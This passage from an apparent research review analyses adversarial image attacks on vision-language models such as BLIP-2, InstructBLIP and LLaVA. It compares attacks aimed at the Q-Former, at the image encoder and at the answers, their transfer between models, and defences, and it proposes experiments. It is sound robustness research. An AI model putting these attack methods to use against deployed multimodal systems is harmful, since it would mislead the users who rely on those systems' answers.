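| Hierarchical refinement | Yes | No, captions and phrases | Yes | Yes | No |
| Texture-constrained attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *VisInject* | Yes, seven | No, from the pool used in the attack | No | One manual trial | Yes |

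Only LAMP combines new images with new questions without changing the text, and it aims for any wrong answer rather than a chosen one. For chosen replies, none of these attacks provides a convincing counterexample to CroPA's near-zero result. This fits the linear example. A shared pattern has only part of its effect on each new image, which may be enough to overcome the right answer's lead over its nearest rival but not its lead over an unrelated phrase.

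## What the attacks show about how image and question are combined

Inferring how a model works from where an attack on it succeeds is harder to justify than it looks, because the attacker changes only the pixels, and the damage passes through every later part of the model before it reaches the answer. Researchers often make such inferences. The LAMP team credited the reach of their patterns to the language model, and Zhang and colleagues concluded from QAVA that the alignment module is a weak point.

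### Aiming at the Q-Former or at the answer

An attack on InstructBLIP's answers did much less damage than an attack on the Q-Former's output when both used random questions. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on eight models, using 25 random questions for the attack on the answers and 10 for the attack on the Q-Former. The table gives VQA scores at 8/255.

| Model | Clean | Attack on the Q-Former | Attack on the answers |
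|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, OPT-2.7B | 45.64 | 19.15 | 34.56 |
| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XL | 62.05 | 32.28 | 29.39 |
| BLIP-2, OPT-6.7B | 48.26 | 19.49 | 15.25 |
| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XXL | 62.10 | 26.93 | 29.11 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XL | 74.54 | 34.31 | 49.78 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-7B | 78.00 | 44.85 | 54.53 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XXL | 73.02 | 34.32 | 48.57 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-13B | 67.87 | 42.90 | 53.19 |

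Targeting the Q-Former did 10 to 15 points more damage on all four versions of InstructBLIP. It was the less damaging attack on two of the four versions of BLIP-2, so the advantage doesn't hold for every model with a Q-Former.

The way the attack on the answers uses random questions may explain part of the difference. It takes the model's reply to the clean image as the label. If a question asks about a bus that isn't in the photograph, that reply might be "red". The attack then makes "red" less likely, which it can do with a change that has little effect on anything else. The attack on the Q-Former instead pushes all 32 of the Q-Former's output vectors away from their values for the clean image, whatever the reply would have been.

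The comparison is better evidence about the search than about the model. At a fixed budget, both attacks choose from the same set of altered images, so the attack on the answers could find any image that the Q-Former attack finds. On InstructBLIP with FlanT5-XL, the attack on the answers left the model's score at 40.91 even when it used all 50 test questions, while the Q-Former attack lowered it to 34.31 with ten random ones. The attack on the answers therefore missed more damaging images within its budget, despite having better information. This is probably because gradients passed back through a large language model guide the search less well than gradients from a point closer to the pixels.

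QAVA's main comparison includes no attack aimed at the image encoder's features, so the result doesn't show whether the weak point is the alignment module or the encoder.

### Whether BLIP-2's Q-Former receives the question

In QAVA's formula, which Zhang and colleagues use for both BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, the Q-Former takes an image and a question. But BLIP-2's Q-Former takes the question only if the model has had the further training for VQA that Li and colleagues describe. *Language Guided Visual Question Answering* (2023), which builds a larger system around the ordinary BLIP-2, notes that the Q-Former takes no text when the model generates an answer.

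The scores suggest that Zhang and colleagues used the ordinary versions. On clean images their BLIP-2 models score between 46 and 62, against 68 to 78 for InstructBLIP, which would be low for models with special VQA training. If so, the question drops out of the loss:

(1/N) · Σᵢ mean[ ( Q(e(x + δ)) − Q(e(x)) )² ] = mean[ ( Q(e(x + δ)) − Q(e(x)) )² ].

The attack is then the same whether it uses ten random questions, one random question or the real test questions. The finding that irrelevant questions suffice is therefore true by construction for half of the eight models.

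InstructBLIP needs another explanation because its Q-Former does receive the question. When Dai and colleagues trained versions whose Q-Former did not receive it, accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 49.2% to 48.2% with Vicuna-7B and from 48.4% to 45.9% with FlanT5-XL. The Vicuna version's accuracy fell much more on questions about videos, from 52.2% to 36.8%. The small losses on photographs fit the suggestion that the question hardly changes what the Q-Former extracts, although the models trained without it may have learned to do nearly as well.

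### A shared encoder or a shared way of combining

Zhang and colleagues also tested each perturbation on models other than the one they had used to compute it. The table shows VQA scores for five of the target models.

| Target | Clean | Perturbation made on the target | Made on other Q-Former models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, OPT-2.7B | 45.64 | 19.15 | 18.07 to 27.26 |
| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XXL | 62.10 | 26.93 | 24.29 to 35.88 |
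| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XL | 74.54 | 34.31 | 38.53 to 45.64 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-7B | 78.00 | 44.85 | 43.41 to 48.10 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.32 | not tested | 63.86 to 68.76 |

Perturbations made on one Q-Former model work almost as well on another. Those made on BLIP-2 with OPT-2.7B lowered the score of InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B to 44.93, compared with 44.85 for perturbations made on InstructBLIP itself. If BLIP-2's Q-Former ignores the question, the BLIP-2 perturbations were made without involving any question, yet they did about as much harm to a model whose Q-Former uses one. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that a question-aware Q-Former protects the answer.

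LLaVA lost only 10 to 14 points, even though the team added two techniques that help perturbations carry over to other models. The same contrast appeared in captioning. Perturbations from InstructBLIP cut the CIDEr score of MiniGPT-4, which uses BLIP-2's encoder and Q-Former, from 89.7 to between 12.9 and 18.0. LLaVA's score fell from 116.9 to between 79.9 and 86.5.

The Q-Former models share two components that LLaVA lacks, the Q-Former itself and the EVA-CLIP encoder, which Dai and colleagues left frozen when they turned BLIP-2 into InstructBLIP. QAVA's transfer results can't separate the effects of the two. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models through Intermediate Projector Guidance* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer because it matches the encoder to each target. Its attack, IPGA, computes a perturbation on the target's encoder joined to a Q-Former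 from an early stage of training, before the Q-Former is connected to a language model. The table compares IPGA with attacks on the encoder alone by the percentage of GQA questions for which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Target | Has a Q-Former | Best encoder-only attack | IPGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Yes | 81.6 | 83.0 |
| InstructBLIP | Yes | 76.8 | 83.2 |
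| MiniGPT-4 | Yes | 64.6 | 66.6 |
| LLaVA | No | 61.2 | 66.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | No | 51.6 | 53.9 |

Attacking the encoder alone achieved most of the success. Adding a Q-Former to the attack raised success by 1 to 6 points, and the gain was about as large on LLaVA, which has no Q-Former. This suggests that QAVA's perturbations transfer mainly because the models share an encoder. That can't be the only reason, since LLaVA remained harder to attack than BLIP-2 even with a matched encoder. The paper is also inconsistent, probably by mistake, about which loss this test used. Its method section gives all the weight to the Q-Former loss, but by its own formula, the value in its list of settings would leave only the encoder loss.

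Cao and colleagues also asked an unrelated question about each altered picture. In a second version of the attack, they let the three Q-Former vectors most similar to the target text change freely and penalized changes in the other 29. This raised InstructBLIP's accuracy on the unrelated questions from 80.5% to 86.0%, and LLaVA's from 74.7% to 76.7%. The larger gain on InstructBLIP suggests that different Q-Former vectors hold somewhat different content. The absolute figures are too high to take at face value, because Dai and colleagues report only 49.5% for a 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP on GQA without any attack. Cao and colleagues must have chosen easier questions or scored more leniently.

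Changing the encoder also changes the whole model's robustness. Malik replaced LLaVA's usual encoder with one trained to withstand attacks, and the VQA v2 score at 8/255 rose from 26.34 to 35.72. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) describes a defense entirely inside Qwen3-VL's image encoder that leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The defense made both question answering and captioning more robust, so at least part of the weakness must lie in the encoder's features.

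### Damaged features that still contain the answer

Bhagwatkar and colleagues varied one part of a LLaVA-style model at a time and attacked the output of the whole model. They paired the same 7-billion-parameter language model with four different image encoders, and APGD at 8/255 reduced VQA v2 accuracy from 65% to 74% on clean images to between 20.79% and 30.38%. Raising CLIP's input resolution from 224 to 336 pixels made little difference to accuracy under attack (27.56% against 26.73%).

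A larger language model helped slightly on VQA v2, where the 13-billion-parameter version kept 45% of its accuracy and the smaller one kept 38%, but it did worse on captions. The team concluded that size does not help, because a language model can't interpret features that the attack has already ruined. Only the results at 8/255 can be used to compare the two model sizes, because the tables for 4/255 and 16/255 repeat many of the smaller model's figures for the larger one, which must be a copying error.

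Two of their other experiments suggest that the features are often less damaged than the model's answers would indicate. In one, they gave a model two encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP, and perturbed only the image sent to DINOv2. CLIP received the clean photograph, yet VQA v2 accuracy fell from 74.35% to 30.29%. The damaged features overrode the intact information that the language model still received from CLIP.

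In the other, they attacked LLaVA with the original question and then asked a reworded version that should have the same answer.

| Model and attack | Clean, original question | Attacked, original question | Attacked, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, PGD | 70.00 | 27.07 | 58.03 |
| LLaVA-7B, APGD | 70.00 | 26.73 | 48.84 |
| LLaVA-13B, PGD | 75.39 | 34.49 | 60.05 |
| LLaVA-13B, APGD | 75.39 | 33.56 | 54.77 |

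Rewording the question restored about half of the accuracy lost under APGD and more under PGD. LLaVA's image encoder never receives the question, so its features were identical for both wordings. Unless the model was guessing, those features must still have contained the information needed for the recovered answers, and the original failures arose from how the language model used the features with the original wording.

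The effect was even larger for captions. When the team put a string of random characters before the same request, the 13-billion-parameter model's CIDEr score under APGD rose from 6.98 to 111.69, close to its clean score. The low score without the string therefore doesn't mean that the attack had erased the scene. This is useful evidence about the model, but it is weak support for using random strings as a defense, because an attacker who knew about the string could compute a perturbation that allowed for it.

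### When a correct description overrides the image

The correct description that protected BLIP-2 against the strong APGD attack also protected InstructBLIP, which named the main object correctly 89.22% of the time under attack and 88.94% of the time without the attack. The description helped LLaVA far less. Cui and colleagues suggested that the Q-Former mixes text with the image and lets the text outweigh the visual signal, while LLaVA keeps its visual tokens separate.

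This explanation could work for InstructBLIP but not for BLIP-2, which showed the strongest effect even though its Q-Former normally has no text to blend with the image. In BLIP-2, as in LLaVA, the description and the image are combined only inside the language model.

Several other differences could be responsible. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP give the language model 32 image vectors, while LLaVA-1.5 gives it 576, so a short description makes up a much smaller share of LLaVA's input. LLaVA's developers also trained its language model on images, while those of the other two kept theirs frozen, which may make those models rely more on text. The attack may also have disrupted CLIP and EVA-CLIP in different ways. The gap also depends on the attack. Under strong PGD, LLaVA with the description reached 57.06% and InstructBLIP 71.61%.

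A model without a Q-Former can also rely on a description. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, studied Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has no Q-Former. They blocked attention from the answer to the image while the model reasoned step by step about how many objects had a given color. Accuracy fell unless the prompt listed the objects with their colors. A list without the colors or unrelated text of the same length did not give the same protection.

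So text can replace the image when it contains the facts the question needs. But blocking attention removes the image's contribution, while an adversarial image keeps supplying false evidence. That may be why the description helped LLaVA much less than expected from these results.

### How image information reaches the answer

Image information can reach the answer by two routes inside the language model. The final position, where the model produces its answer, can attend directly to the image vectors, or it can attend to the vectors for the question's words after they have taken in image information. *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs* (2025) found strong interactions between image and instruction in the early layers, so any damage in the image features could enter the question's vectors there.

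Salazar, Frank and colleagues (*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) tested which route models use. They took pairs of pictures with different answers to the same question, such as a photograph and its mirror image for a question about left and right. While the model processed one picture, they replaced the vectors for the question's words with those from when it processed the other. If the answer switched to match the other picture, the visual information that determined it had come through the question's vectors.

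They also blocked each route in turn and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-4B on photographs.

| Task | Answers that followed the replaced question vectors | Change when the answer can't attend to the image | Change when the question can't attend to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Relating two objects | 91.4% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
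| Locating an object | 89.9% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

The model normally names objects by the direct route, but blocking that route did not make it worse at naming them, because the question's vectors also held enough information to do so. Salazar and colleagues confirmed this by giving the model pure noise as an image and inserting question vectors from a run with the real photograph. The model still named the object correctly 81.9% of the time. They conclude that blocking a route shows what a model can do without it, which may differ from what the model usually does. *From Vision to Language* (2026) also blocks attention from text to image, in every layer at once, so the same caution would apply to its results.

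Osaka and colleagues found a similar pattern for short answers to counting questions about photographs. Blocking the question's access to the image in the earlier layers lowered accuracy, while blocking the answer's access had no observable effect. The question's vectors already contain the necessary image information by the time the model begins a short answer.

Both routes start from the same image features, so an attack on the encoder can change the answer through either one. An attack computed through the whole model might exploit only the route that matters for its own question, which could be one reason it transfers poorly to a different kind of question. This probably doesn't explain why rewording the question helps, since Salazar and colleagues found that paraphrases did not change the route. None of these studies used adversarial images, so the link between routes and attacks remains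 a hypothesis.

### What a successful attack can establish

A successful attack establishes that damage can travel along a pathway. It doesn't establish that normal answers depend on that pathway. Suppose that the score for the right answer is

s = a + 10b,

where a varies between −1 and 1 across ordinary photographs and b only between −0.01 and 0.01. Normal answers then depend almost entirely on a, because b never changes the score by more than 0.1 in either direction. But an attacker who finds pixels that move b by 1 changes the score by 10. The attack on b would be spectacularly successful, and anyone who inferred from it that the model normally relies on b would be wrong.

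The experiment with two encoders shows that DINOv2's features can ruin an answer, but the model might answer nearly as well without them. A failed attack is equally ambiguous, because the search for a perturbation may have been poor. This happened when the attack on the answers did less damage than QAVA with the same budget.

Better-matched models would help show whether perturbations transfer because models share an image encoder or because they combine image and question in the same way. One could train four models with the same language model and data, pairing EVA-CLIP and CLIP each with a Q-Former and with a simple projection. Perturbations computed on the model with EVA-CLIP and a Q-Former should then harm the other models as follows:

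| Other model | If the shared encoder matters | If the shared Q-Former matters |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP with a projection | Large loss | Small loss |
| CLIP with a Q-Former | Small loss | Large loss |
| CLIP with a projection | Small loss | Small loss |

Testing the role of the question requires a different pair of models. Dai and colleagues have already trained suitable versions of InstructBLIP, with and without the question in the Q-Former, on the same frozen encoder. A researcher could compute perturbations on that encoder alone, so that both models received identical damaged features, and ask each model many questions per image. If the question helps the Q-Former avoid the damage, the model whose Q-Former receives it should lose a smaller share of its clean score, especially on questions about content that the attack did not target. If both models lose the same share, the question gives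 no protection in the Q-Former.

Attacking a model whose image encoder also takes the question as input would be a stronger test, because the image features could change with the question. Researchers could then replace the question's vectors in an attacked run with clean ones, as Salazar and colleagues did with ordinary pictures, to see which route the damage took through the language model.
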